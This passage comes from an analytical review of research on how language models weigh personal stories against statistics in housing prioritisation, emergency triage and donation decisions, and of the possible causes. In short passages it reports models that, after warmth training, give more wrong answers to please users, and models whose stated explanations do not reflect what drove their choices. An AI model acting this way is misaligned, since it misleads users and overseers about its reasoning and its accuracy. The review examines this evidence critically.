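| Llama against VI-SPDAT (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with the city's other official score, which measures medical frailty, ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

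The low agreement between runs limits how much agreement the other rows can show. As a rough rule, a ranking's correlation with a perfectly stable score can be no higher than the square root of its agreement between runs. For DeepSeek, that limit is about 0.69 for single adults and 0.16 for young people. Pokharel and colleagues estimated which answers had driven each ranking and found mostly different ones in each run. Questions that households had left blank were often among the most influential. The coefficient of consistency, a test for circular choices, could show whether a model also lacks a stable order within a single run.

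Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were weak but always negative, which may reflect a different policy on whom to house first. The prompt asked which household to "prioritize for transitional housing" without saying to put the most vulnerable first, but the researchers treated each choice as a judgement that the household was more vulnerable. They also gave eight other models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households from an earlier study of 458 people. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models consistently favoured the household at lower risk. A model with that preference would tend to reverse a vulnerability ranking even if it read every answer correctly. Llama 3 8B was not among the eight, so this explanation is a guess.

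The eight models also tended to give the same answer when shown the same pair again. The instability in the rankings may therefore come from the small models or the long questionnaires, and a current model might do much better.

The researchers also measured how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive housing help. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a household that received help ranks above one that did not. A random ranking would score 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek at most 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, including both official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The low scores are partly because placements depend heavily on which housing is free that week.

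### The flaws of the official score

The VI-SPDAT predicts poorly for families and young people, which is another reason not to treat its scores as the correct answer. It relies on what people are willing to tell an assessor who may have little training. The questions include whether they sell prescribed painkillers, exchange sex for money or have legal problems that could lead to jail. A parent who fears losing custody of a child has good reason to answer "no", which could lower the family's score and its chance of housing. By 2022, researchers were discussing how communities should allocate services after the tool's withdrawal.

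Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but defend the comparison, arguing that official scores come out of a social and political process and so represent a collective decision about who should come first. This is a fair reason to object when a model departs from the score without permission, but it doesn't show that the model misjudged anyone's need. Because the files contain no narratives, the departures also can't show that a narrative overrode an indicator.

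### From a medical record to a conversation

Srirag and colleagues used a task with a clearer rule, the Emergency Severity Index, which most American emergency departments use to sort patients into five levels. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment (level 1), and then whether the patient is at high risk, confused or in severe pain (level 2). For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, the patient will need. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3, or level 2 if the vital signs are dangerous. The prompt included these rules, so errors are less likely to reflect a difference in policy than they were in St. Louis.

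The researchers took 425 real emergency records, spread almost evenly over the five levels, and presented each in two forms. One was the complete record as text, with labelled fields for the complaint, symptoms and vital signs. The other was a conversation between a nurse and the patient that a language model wrote from the record. The six models under test received the conversation in stages and gave a level five times, first after four turns, which covered the chief complaint (the patient's reason for coming), and then after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

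The measure of agreement with the correct levels was quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error expected by chance)

The error is the square of the number of levels between the model's answer and the correct one, so being two levels out counts four times as much as being one level out. The chance figure is the average error when the model's answers are paired with the correct levels at random. Perfect agreement scores 1. If cases are spread evenly over the five levels, a system that always answers "3" has an average error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The chance figure is also 2, so the system scores 0.

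The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 50 of the conversations, in which a model could commit to a level or wait for more at each checkpoint.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation | At commitment (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
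| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |

Three clinicians took the commitment test on the same 50 conversations and scored 0.929, 0.943 and 0.887. The paper's abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929, omitting the 0.943 reported in its table. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns before committing, whereas most models usually committed at the second or third checkpoint. The clinicians co-authored the paper but did not see the correct levels, and they had three months to two years of emergency experience. Their scores suggest that the conversations contained enough information to find the correct level.

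Answering too early does not fully explain the low scores in the last column. The smaller Gemma model scored 0.385 when it had to answer after four turns, the earliest possible point, but 0.009 when it could choose when to answer. The option to wait may have made the answers worse, though the two results come from different sets of cases, and 50 cases allow only a rough estimate.

The artificial dialogue may explain part of the drop in scores from records to conversations. On a separate set of 50 conversations written by clinicians, the models scored between 0.481 and 0.629 after the last turn. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, matching its score on the complete records. This comparison is only suggestive because the patients were different and the uncertainty is large (roughly 0.37 to 0.83 for Gemma 4 31B).

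Changing how the models reasoned did not close the gap. Srirag and colleagues ran the main experiment with extended reasoning off, and separately tested turning it on, giving the model a step-by-step plan, and taking the most common of five answers. With the whole artificial conversation, Claude's score fell from 0.346 to 0.289 with extended reasoning, 0.263 with the plan, and 0.287 with the most common answer. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score after four turns from 0.316 to 0.366, but slightly lowered its score at the end of the conversation. Some smaller models also made slight gains, but none came close to its score on complete records.

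### Deleting, moving and shuffling the evidence

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that they choose a triage level when they read the complaint and then fail to revise that level properly. The researchers tested this by editing the artificial conversations and measuring the change in kappa.

Deleting the first four turns lowered the score at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21. Deleting blocks of later turns mostly made little difference. This fits the idea that the opening matters most, but the effect faded as the conversation continued. After the last turn, scores were only 0.01 to 0.09 lower without the opening, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the six models.

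The reordering tests are evidence against anchoring in the usual sense of relying too heavily on whatever comes first. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, the final scores stayed within about 0.03 of the originals. Shuffling the turns reduced the scores at the first checkpoint, when the model might not yet have seen the complaint, but made no clear difference once it had seen everything. The model may rely heavily on what the complaint says, apparently regardless of where it appears. Kappa measures only agreement with the correct level, so it could stay the same if a deletion corrected some answers and made others wrong.

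The models could find relevant facts in the later turns. When the researchers removed the opening and asked for the chief complaint, even the weakest model wrote something fairly close to the original. This may explain why removing the opening mattered less by the end of the conversation. Claude and GPT-5.5 also looked for red flags, such as dangerous vital signs or confusion. In the artificial conversations, they agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients.

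But finding these facts did not lead to better decisions. For the four models whose probabilities they could read, the researchers calculated surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave the correct level, so lower values are better. Average surprisal rose in all four as the conversation continued. For Qwen 3.5 9B, it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, equivalent to a fall in the typical probability of the correct level from 11% to 5%. The researchers describe this as extracting the evidence but failing to integrate it.

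Overconfidence could also produce this pattern. A system that gave each level a 20% chance would have a surprisal of 1.61, lower (better) than that of any of the four models, even though all four chose levels better than chance. This can happen when a model is almost certain of its wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B had the best final kappa but the worst surprisal, at 10.27. Its later turns may mainly have increased its confidence in answers that were already wrong. Under either explanation, the later evidence affected the model, so "anchoring" is a misleading name if it suggests that evidence after the complaint had no effect.

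In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from inside smaller models. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open models as the models read 60 medical cases. The classifier identified the cases that might need emergency care almost perfectly (AUC 0.95 to 1.00), but the signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its answer. A model doesn't necessarily use the information a classifier can read from its activity, but both results lend some support to systems that have a model extract the facts and then apply a fixed rule.

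The models also made similar errors. Their answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, which underestimated the urgency of the sickest patients and overestimated that of many of the least urgent. By the end of the artificial conversations, the average agreement between two models was 0.733, while the best agreement between a model and the correct levels was 0.457. A hospital that took a vote among several models would therefore still make most of the same mistakes.

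### Is a chief complaint a story?

A chief complaint is usually a few words, such as "chest pain", and it is evidence about urgency. Under the official rules, nurses consider it early, along with the vital signs. It also appears in the complete records, on which the models did much better. Srirag and colleagues did not compare vivid complaints with plain ones, so their study can't show that vividness had any effect. Giving too much weight to a relevant fact such as "chest pain" is a different error from following a narrative that adds no information.

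The conversational format is a more plausible cause than vividness. In conversation, the same facts arrive out of order, in everyday language and mixed with small talk, instead of in labelled fields. But everyday language alone does not seem to be enough. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 60 cases that clinicians had written to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The models received each case both in its original structured form and rewritten in a patient's own words with the same facts.

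| Form of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters | 84.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% |

Models did slightly better with the patient's own words than with the structured form when they answered with a letter, and slightly worse when they answered in free text. They underrated the urgency of the four clear emergencies 17% of the time with the structured form, 21% with the patient's words and a letter answer, and 50% with the patient's words and a free-text answer. In every free-text error, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day, often adding that they should go to hospital if a blood sugar reading or some other check came back bad. The language models that graded the answers classified this advice as "within 24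 to 48 hours", which is less urgent than the same day and leaves out the condition for going to hospital.

Srirag and colleagues asked for a single number, so the scoring of prose cannot explain their results. Each case in the replication was also a single message. The remaining possible explanations are the back-and-forth conversation and the artificial writing. Current models can triage some kinds of written question well. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about respiratory problems, though the cases and the urgency scale were different.

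### A friend's remark

The original study of ChatGPT Health came closer to testing for override, because it added a remark without changing the clinical facts. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each of the 60 cases. Half the versions included a remark attributed to a friend or relative, which was either falsely reassuring ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or falsely alarming. The remark appeared near the start of the message, just before the symptoms.

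The remark affected borderline cases, for which physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The remark had no detectable effect in clear cases that needed prompt care. According to the study's supplementary tables, the system underestimated the urgency of 17.9% of these cases without a remark and 13.4% with one.

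According to the study's abstract, most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 out of 40, and eight of those 40 shifts happened without a remark. The published totals also combine reassuring and alarming remarks, so they do not show how often the system moved in the direction the friend suggested.

This is good evidence that a remark with almost no medical value can change a close decision. It is weaker evidence of override, which requires the indicators to favour one answer, because physicians had judged both levels reasonable in the borderline cases and 30 of the 32 shifted responses stayed within the acceptable range. A small effect can still matter when help is scarce, since a remark from one patient's friend could decide which of two nearly tied patients gets the last appointment.

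Other models may react differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 versions of each of the two emergency cases that listed only symptoms and history. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the diabetes case, and its answers varied most when the remark was present.

In the asthma case, the patient's peak flow was 62% of their personal best and their carbon dioxide was slightly high. Three physicians had classed the case as an emergency, but ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 versions. Its explanations repeatedly mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, as if this outweighed the measurements.

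But speaking in full sentences is a real clinical sign, and the system's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice. Without the measurements, the system underrated the case slightly more often, in 15 of 16 versions, so the measurements may have had some effect. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the case had to be an emergency. The apparent underrating could therefore be an ordinary medical disagreement rather than a sign that the description outweighed the measurements.

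### Emotional and uncertain wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tone more directly. GPT-4o rewrote patients' messages in a more "colorful" style, mainly by adding words such as "really" and "very", or in a less certain style with words such as "maybe". Other rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five older models and ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

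GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 91.7% on the original cases to about 80% on the colourful ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tone because the 91.7% includes exam-style cases, and the researchers changed the tone only in online forum posts and cancer patients' messages.

A fairer comparison matched each rewrite with its own original and kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 14.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for MedGemma. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but removing the cases in which their decision changed almost guaranteed that the physicians would look stable. This filter removed 9% to 27% of the cases with altered tone, depending on the question and the style.

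The models changed their recommendations when the wording changed, even though the physicians' decision stayed the same. Emotion is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o scored about as badly on the uncertain messages as on the colourful ones, and changes of gender also greatly reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek and Qwen. This looks more like a general sensitivity to rewording than a tendency to favour patients who sound distressed. Testing a neutral paraphrase would have helped to distinguish the two. The rewrites, such as "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", were also very mild compared with a newspaper story about a poisoned child.

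### Systems already in use

ChatGPT Health was the only deployed product in these tests of wording, and it was tested on invented patients. None of the tests examined a system that reads real applicants' free text to help decide who gets housing or aid.

Records from a working triage service can show what people ask and what advice they get, but not why they get that advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offered a fixed questionnaire and a conversational interface that used a language model. For the conversations, the data include the recommended level of care and labels for the user's sentiment at the start and end. An auditor could check whether users who sounded distressed received more urgent advice. But distressed users may also be sicker, so the auditor would have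 to run the same symptoms through the system again in calmer words to see whether the tone affected the advice.

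## Why models might favour a story: proposed causes and the experiments that bear on them

An auditor who finds that calmer wording changes a system's advice still does not know why. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each calls for a different fix. If models learned from charity appeals to favour stories, developers would need to change the training data, but a model that misuses rates may only need to write out its calculations. Nobody appears to have compared the proposed causes on an allocation task, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as coin tosses, cancer biology and a game with two urns.

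### Habits copied from human text

Base models presumably learn from many charity appeals that lead with one child, and from the psychology papers about them. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan asked models to define the identifiable victim effect, and 94.5% of the answers were correct. Published text also over-represents unusual events, because few people write about ordinary ones. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) cites evidence that base models rank infrequent actions above common ones, apparently for this reason. A model that learned about lead poisoning from news features could likewise treat a striking case as typical.

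The best evidence that biases begin in the base model comes from an experiment that swapped the instruction data used in later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases known from psychology, such as anchoring and framing, by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing the biasing element. Models that shared a base model had more similar scores than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

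The few scores published for the untuned models are close to zero, so the biases seem to appear only after tuning. One score measures how far prior beliefs affect a model's judgement of valid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1. With their original tuning, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the base model has a latent tendency that tuning reveals or modifies.

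OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text caused the results. A finding about anchoring and framing also may not carry over to generosity towards a named child.

Charity appeals also mix argument with description, and a model may learn different things from each. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained two small base models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. The sets in each pair differed in one feature, such as whether the passages used emotion words. Brazilek and Dunn then measured how much more probable an answer favouring animal welfare was under each model than an alternative with nearly the same vocabulary.

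Training the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on passages with confident claims left this preference 0.19 higher than training it on matching passages without them. The difference was 0.17 for emotion words and 0.16 for narrative structure, while concrete sensory detail left the preference 0.06 lower. The preference was 0.77 before training and most training sets reduced it, so many of the "stronger" passages still lowered it, but by less than their matches did. In the larger Mistral 7B, narrative structure added only 0.03, and the effect of emotion words could have been due to chance.

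Brazilek and Dunn used "narrative structure" to mean a sequence of actions, in which a crew member opens a vent, looks inside and spots a trapped animal, rather than a static description of the same scene. If charity appeals have taught models to give to Rokia, the sentence promising that a gift will change her life may therefore have taught them more than the details about her braids. But Brazilek and Dunn measured general support for animal welfare, and a model could strongly support animal welfare and still choose to help a thousand animals over one with a story. Their significance tests also compare five runs on the same 100 passages, so other passages might give different results.

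### Training that rewards warm answers

Instruction tuning usually includes training on people's ratings of the model's answers. If raters prefer caring replies, the model may learn to respond warmly whenever someone describes suffering, and this warmth could affect how much money it recommends giving.

Raiyan's main evidence for this explanation is that LLaMA 3 70B had a d of 0.47 as a base model and 1.38 after tuning. The increase looks much less impressive in dollars:

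| LLaMA 3 70B | Named child | Statistics | Gap | Standard deviation implied by d | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | $1.83 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.72 | 1.38 |

The gap grew by only 13 cents, but d nearly tripled because the tuned model's answers varied much less. Going by the published p-value, the base model's true gap could be anywhere from about 10 cents to $1.60, so tuning may not have widened it. The tuned model's gap might have been larger without the $5 limit. Still, the comparison is stronger evidence that the preference existed before tuning than that tuning strengthened it, which favours the explanation that models copy the preference from human text.

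The two versions differ in more than warmth. Raiyan notes that their data, training objectives and output settings may differ, and calls the comparison suggestive in a footnote, but treats the effect of training on human feedback as established in the paper's conclusion. A tuned model is also better at following instructions, and some prompts tell it to answer as a person would. It could give Rokia more because it is better at imitating a person.

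Raiyan's other comparisons add little evidence about whether instruction tuning causes the effect. The results for the smaller LLaMA 3 8B are uninformative because its tuned version always gave the maximum. Raiyan also cites the much larger effect in GPT-OSS-120B than in GPT-OSS-20B, but both are tuned, so this comparison tests size rather than tuning. Instruction tuning alone isn't enough to produce the effect, since GPT-5.2 is also tuned and gave more to the millions.

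*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a cleaner experiment, which trained models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. The warmer models gave more incorrect answers, especially when the user had stated a belief. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but the errors were on questions with known answers, and many involved a user whom the model might be trying to please, whereas the four-year-old in Southgate is not the user.

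In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) also suspect human feedback. They conjecture that training on it makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. They gave models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, on which most people give answers that economists consider irrational. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, newer or larger models were more accurate. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

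Sixteen questions are too few to establish this, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways. But the distinction between preference and belief is useful. How much to give Rokia is a matter of preference and which district has more lead poisoning is a matter of belief, so a model could show a large identifiable victim effect and still read the testing table correctly.

### Emotion-like internal states

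Raiyan looked for a counterpart to human sympathy in the experiment with one child or eight, by having the models rate from 1 to 7 how worried, upset or compassionate the description made them feel. A mediation analysis then divides the effect of the story on the gift into a part associated with these ratings and a remainder. For each kind of feeling,

part through the feeling = (effect of story on rating) × (link between rating and gift)

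Of the total effect of 0.41, 0.111 went through distress and 0.024 through empathy, leaving 0.28. The ratings therefore accounted for about a third of the effect, mostly through distress.

The order of the answers makes this analysis hard to interpret. The prompt asked for the donation before the ratings. Because a language model writes its answer in sequence, the written ratings could not have influenced the donation, though the donation could have influenced them. A model that has just written "$5" is likely to continue as a generous person would, by reporting strong feelings. The ratings might still reflect something inside the model that also affected the donation, but the analysis can't establish that. The full stories also described illness and danger in more detail, which could have raised the ratings and the donation separately.

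Another of Raiyan's results fits poorly with the emotional explanation. The link from stories through distress to giving was stronger for a single child than for a group. If distress were the main cause, stories should have raised gifts to the single child more, but they raised gifts to the group more.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotion-like states inside a model instead of asking the model about them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and averaged that activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a pattern specific to each one that they call an emotion vector.

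The researchers then tested whether these vectors affect what the model prefers. They had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift correlated strongly with how well that emotion's vector had predicted the original preferences (r = 0.85).

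This is causal evidence that emotion-like states can change a model's choices, though Sofroniew and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the model feels anything. The preference experiment did not involve dividing help between victims. It is also unclear whether such states would raise or lower donations, because a pleasant emotion made an activity more attractive, but a description of a starving child would presumably activate vectors such as "sad" or "afraid".

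The same paper also weakens the assumption that only stories are emotional. In prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", changing only the dose changed how strongly the emotion vectors responded, so a number can evidently activate them if it means that someone is in danger. "20 per 1,000" may have less effect than a story because it is less obvious what it means for a child, and a sentence explaining what elevated lead does might narrow the difference.

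### Relevance before rigour

A model might rely on a story because its wording resembles the question, in which case it would do so even if the story were dull. A newspaper article about a poisoned child in Southgate contains many of the words in the official's question (lead, children, Southgate), while a health department's spreadsheet may instead contain a column heading and a district code.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found this tendency in models now several generations old, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat. They collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then had a model answer each question after seeing one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

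The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not raise the win rate and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no new information about aspartame. Among the unedited paragraphs, those most similar to the question also won more often, except with GPT-4.

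This fits Maya Bar-Hillel's explanation of base-rate neglect in people, which is also based on apparent relevance. Changes of style mattered little, so the result doesn't support the idea that models favour vivid prose. However, Wan and colleagues did not compare a personal story with a table, and a finding about GPT-4 may not apply to a model from late 2026.

A newer benchmark measures how far each piece of evidence moves a model. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built it from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as a claim that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true after each. The weight of a piece of evidence is

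weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

in units called decibans. The note about the violent ex-partner, which multiplied the household's odds of harm by ten, had a weight of 10 decibans. The newspaper article about Southgate should have a weight of about zero.

When a model's odds move by one deciban, the odds that the hypothesis is true should also differ by one deciban on average. β is the actual difference per deciban of the model's movement, so a value below 1 means that the model overreacts. Qwen3 without reasoning had a β of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but also overreacted, and only a version of Qwen3 trained for this task came close to 1, at 0.89.

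A model that overreacts to evidence in general will probably overreact to a newspaper article too. If a researcher adds only the article and the answer changes, they could mistake this general fault for a special effect of narrative. They could catch the mistake by also testing the model with a dry but equally uninformative paragraph.

Two of the benchmark's results look like a preference for surface relevance, with a shared name counting for more than a shared mechanism. Compared with biologists' ranking of the evidence, every model gave too much weight to indirect evidence that mentioned the same genetic variant as the hypothesis, and too little to experiments on a different drug that works in the same way.

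Another result counts against the idea that models prefer particular cases to summaries. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to statistics summarising a drug's effects on all genes than to measurements of specific genes, although biologists considered the summaries less relevant. But the benchmark's evidence consists entirely of structured experimental results, so Igoe and colleagues' findings don't show how models would weigh a summary against a story.

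### Weak use of numbers

A model might follow a story simply because it uses the accompanying figures poorly, just as a person who can't work out what "20 per 1,000" implies has little to weigh against a story about a four-year-old.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full list of tosses ("H T H H...") or only the totals. For someone with no other information about the coin, the probability that the next toss will be heads is

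(k + 1) / (n + 2)

after k heads in n tosses. The list and the totals give the same k and n, so they should have the same effect. The researchers then added 16 new tosses to see how much the old ones were worth to the model:

worth of old tosses = 16 × (influence of old tosses ÷ influence of new tosses)

If a model treats 64 old tosses correctly, they have four times the influence of 16 new ones, so the formula gives 16 × 4 = 64. The actual results ranged from 20 to 53 when the old tosses were presented as a list and from 9 to 151 when they were presented as totals, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest.

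This is a serious weakness, but it does not consistently favour individual cases over numbers. New tosses stated as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out one by one, both in the smaller models and in two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B. A list of heads and tails is not a story about a person, but the result rules out the simple theory that a model always responds more to instances than to a total.

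Writing out the arithmetic largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old and new counts and added them. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a list or only the totals. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

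Current models can also combine a base rate with new evidence almost perfectly when the prompt sets out the problem. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used two urns containing red and blue chips in different proportions. The prompt gave the chance that each urn had been chosen, showed the model one chip and told it to use Bayes's rule. For example, suppose the red urn has a 30% chance of being chosen, and 70% of its chips are red, against 30% in the blue urn. If the chip is red,

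odds after = (30/70) × (70/30) = 1

or a probability of 50%. A person who neglected the base rate would say 70%. In nine of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the typical answer matched the correct one almost exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate, with a typical error equivalent to answering 54% instead of 50%.

These models can therefore do base-rate calculations, but they may still neglect a base rate if nobody tells them to use it or if they don't notice it in a table. In Igoe and colleagues' benchmark, telling models that half of the hypotheses were true made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made the models worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. Using Southgate's figures without instructions is harder than solving the urn problem, and closer to the biology task.

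### Descriptions that trigger a learned rule

The urn game was designed mainly to test whether the description of another participant affected the model's responses. The model saw its own chip, and the other participant reported the colour of a chip they had drawn from the same urn. The participant told the truth 80% of the time, but the model had to estimate this rate itself. Arnold and colleagues changed only the participant's description, from "another participant" to, for example, "a Black male professor".

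The estimate of reliability determines how much the report counts. If 70% of the red urn's chips are red, a red report from someone who is 80% reliable is 1.6 times as likely with the red urn as with the blue one. At 50% reliability, the report is equally likely with either urn, so it provides no evidence about which one it is.

Models often chose exactly 50%, which meant discarding the participant's report. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models, did this in 13% of sessions when the participant had no description, 17% when the participant was a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when he was a Black one. Across all the matched descriptions, it discarded 46% of reports from Black participants and 9% from white participants. When it did use a report, it trusted Black participants slightly more (85%, against 81%), so an audit that left out the discarded reports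 would have found a small bias in favour of Black participants.

Arnold and colleagues argue that models learn in training not to judge people by race, and that discarding the report is an easy way to avoid doing so. Luna's explanations support this. For a Black male professor, it wrote that it would not adjust reliability for race, gender or profession, then chose 50%. When models discarded a report from a "Black" participant in English, their explanations mentioned identity in 65% of cases. In Spanish, the figure was 70% for *afrodescendiente* but zero for *negro*, although both words describe the same group.

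However, the explanations are not reliable evidence of the cause. Similar wording accompanied estimates anywhere from 50% to 100%. Irrelevant traits with no connection to discrimination, such as being tall or left-handed, also increased the share of discarded reports. The models may have learned a broader rule against relying on personal descriptions, or an extra detail may draw attention to how little information is available about the person.

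The behaviour also varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra discarded slightly more reports from white participants than from Black ones. The error is to treat one stranger's report as worthless but not another's when their evidence is the same. Treating both as worthless is not obviously wrong when nothing is known about either stranger's honesty.

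Telling the model to treat participants' descriptions as "irrelevant to their reliability" made it discard more reports, between 63% and 93% from every group, including participants with no description. At low reasoning effort, a warning that reports were not always accurate also raised the share Luna discarded, from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants.

Adding feedback to the game worked better. Over twelve rounds, the researchers scored each estimate and showed the model whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants had fallen below two percentage points in at least four of the five configurations tested. When the researchers scored the estimates without revealing whether the reports were true, most models discarded more reports. A housing office would find the successful version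 hard to copy because it may never learn whether a household's account was accurate.

This mechanism mostly works against the person described, so it can't explain why Rokia receives more than the millions. It could explain why a model discards a caseworker's note about a violent ex-partner along with the personal details around it, causing the household to lose its place. A related rule to protect disadvantaged groups might also account for the extra trust Luna gave Black participants. That rule would fit Gibson and colleagues' finding that a minority or lower-income background raised a patient's priority for treatment, and it wouldn't require sympathy or a story.

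### The likeliest causes and how to separate them

Copying from human text is the best-supported explanation for the donation effect. The base version of LLaMA 3 70B already favoured the named child, and Itzhak and colleagues' experiments swapping instruction data between models suggest that this data is not usually the main source of a model's biases. Both findings are indirect evidence, since nobody has removed charity appeals from a model's training data to see whether the effect disappears.

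For systems that search the web, as in the lead study, surface relevance is at least as plausible an explanation. Wan and colleagues changed the text and saw the answers change, which is stronger evidence than comparing two different models. This explanation ranks second only because the models they tested are old and the newer biological results are open to other interpretations.

Learned rules about descriptions come third. The urn game is the most tightly controlled of these experiments and used recent models, but it mainly shows how a description can reduce someone's influence. Warmth training comes next, because the only direct comparison found almost no change in dollar amounts. Weak use of numbers can cause bad allocations but doesn't explain why the mistakes would favour stories. Emotion-like states have the least support, mainly because nobody has tested them on this task. They may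 also be compatible with the first explanation, since a model could reproduce human generosity through emotion concepts it learned from human text.

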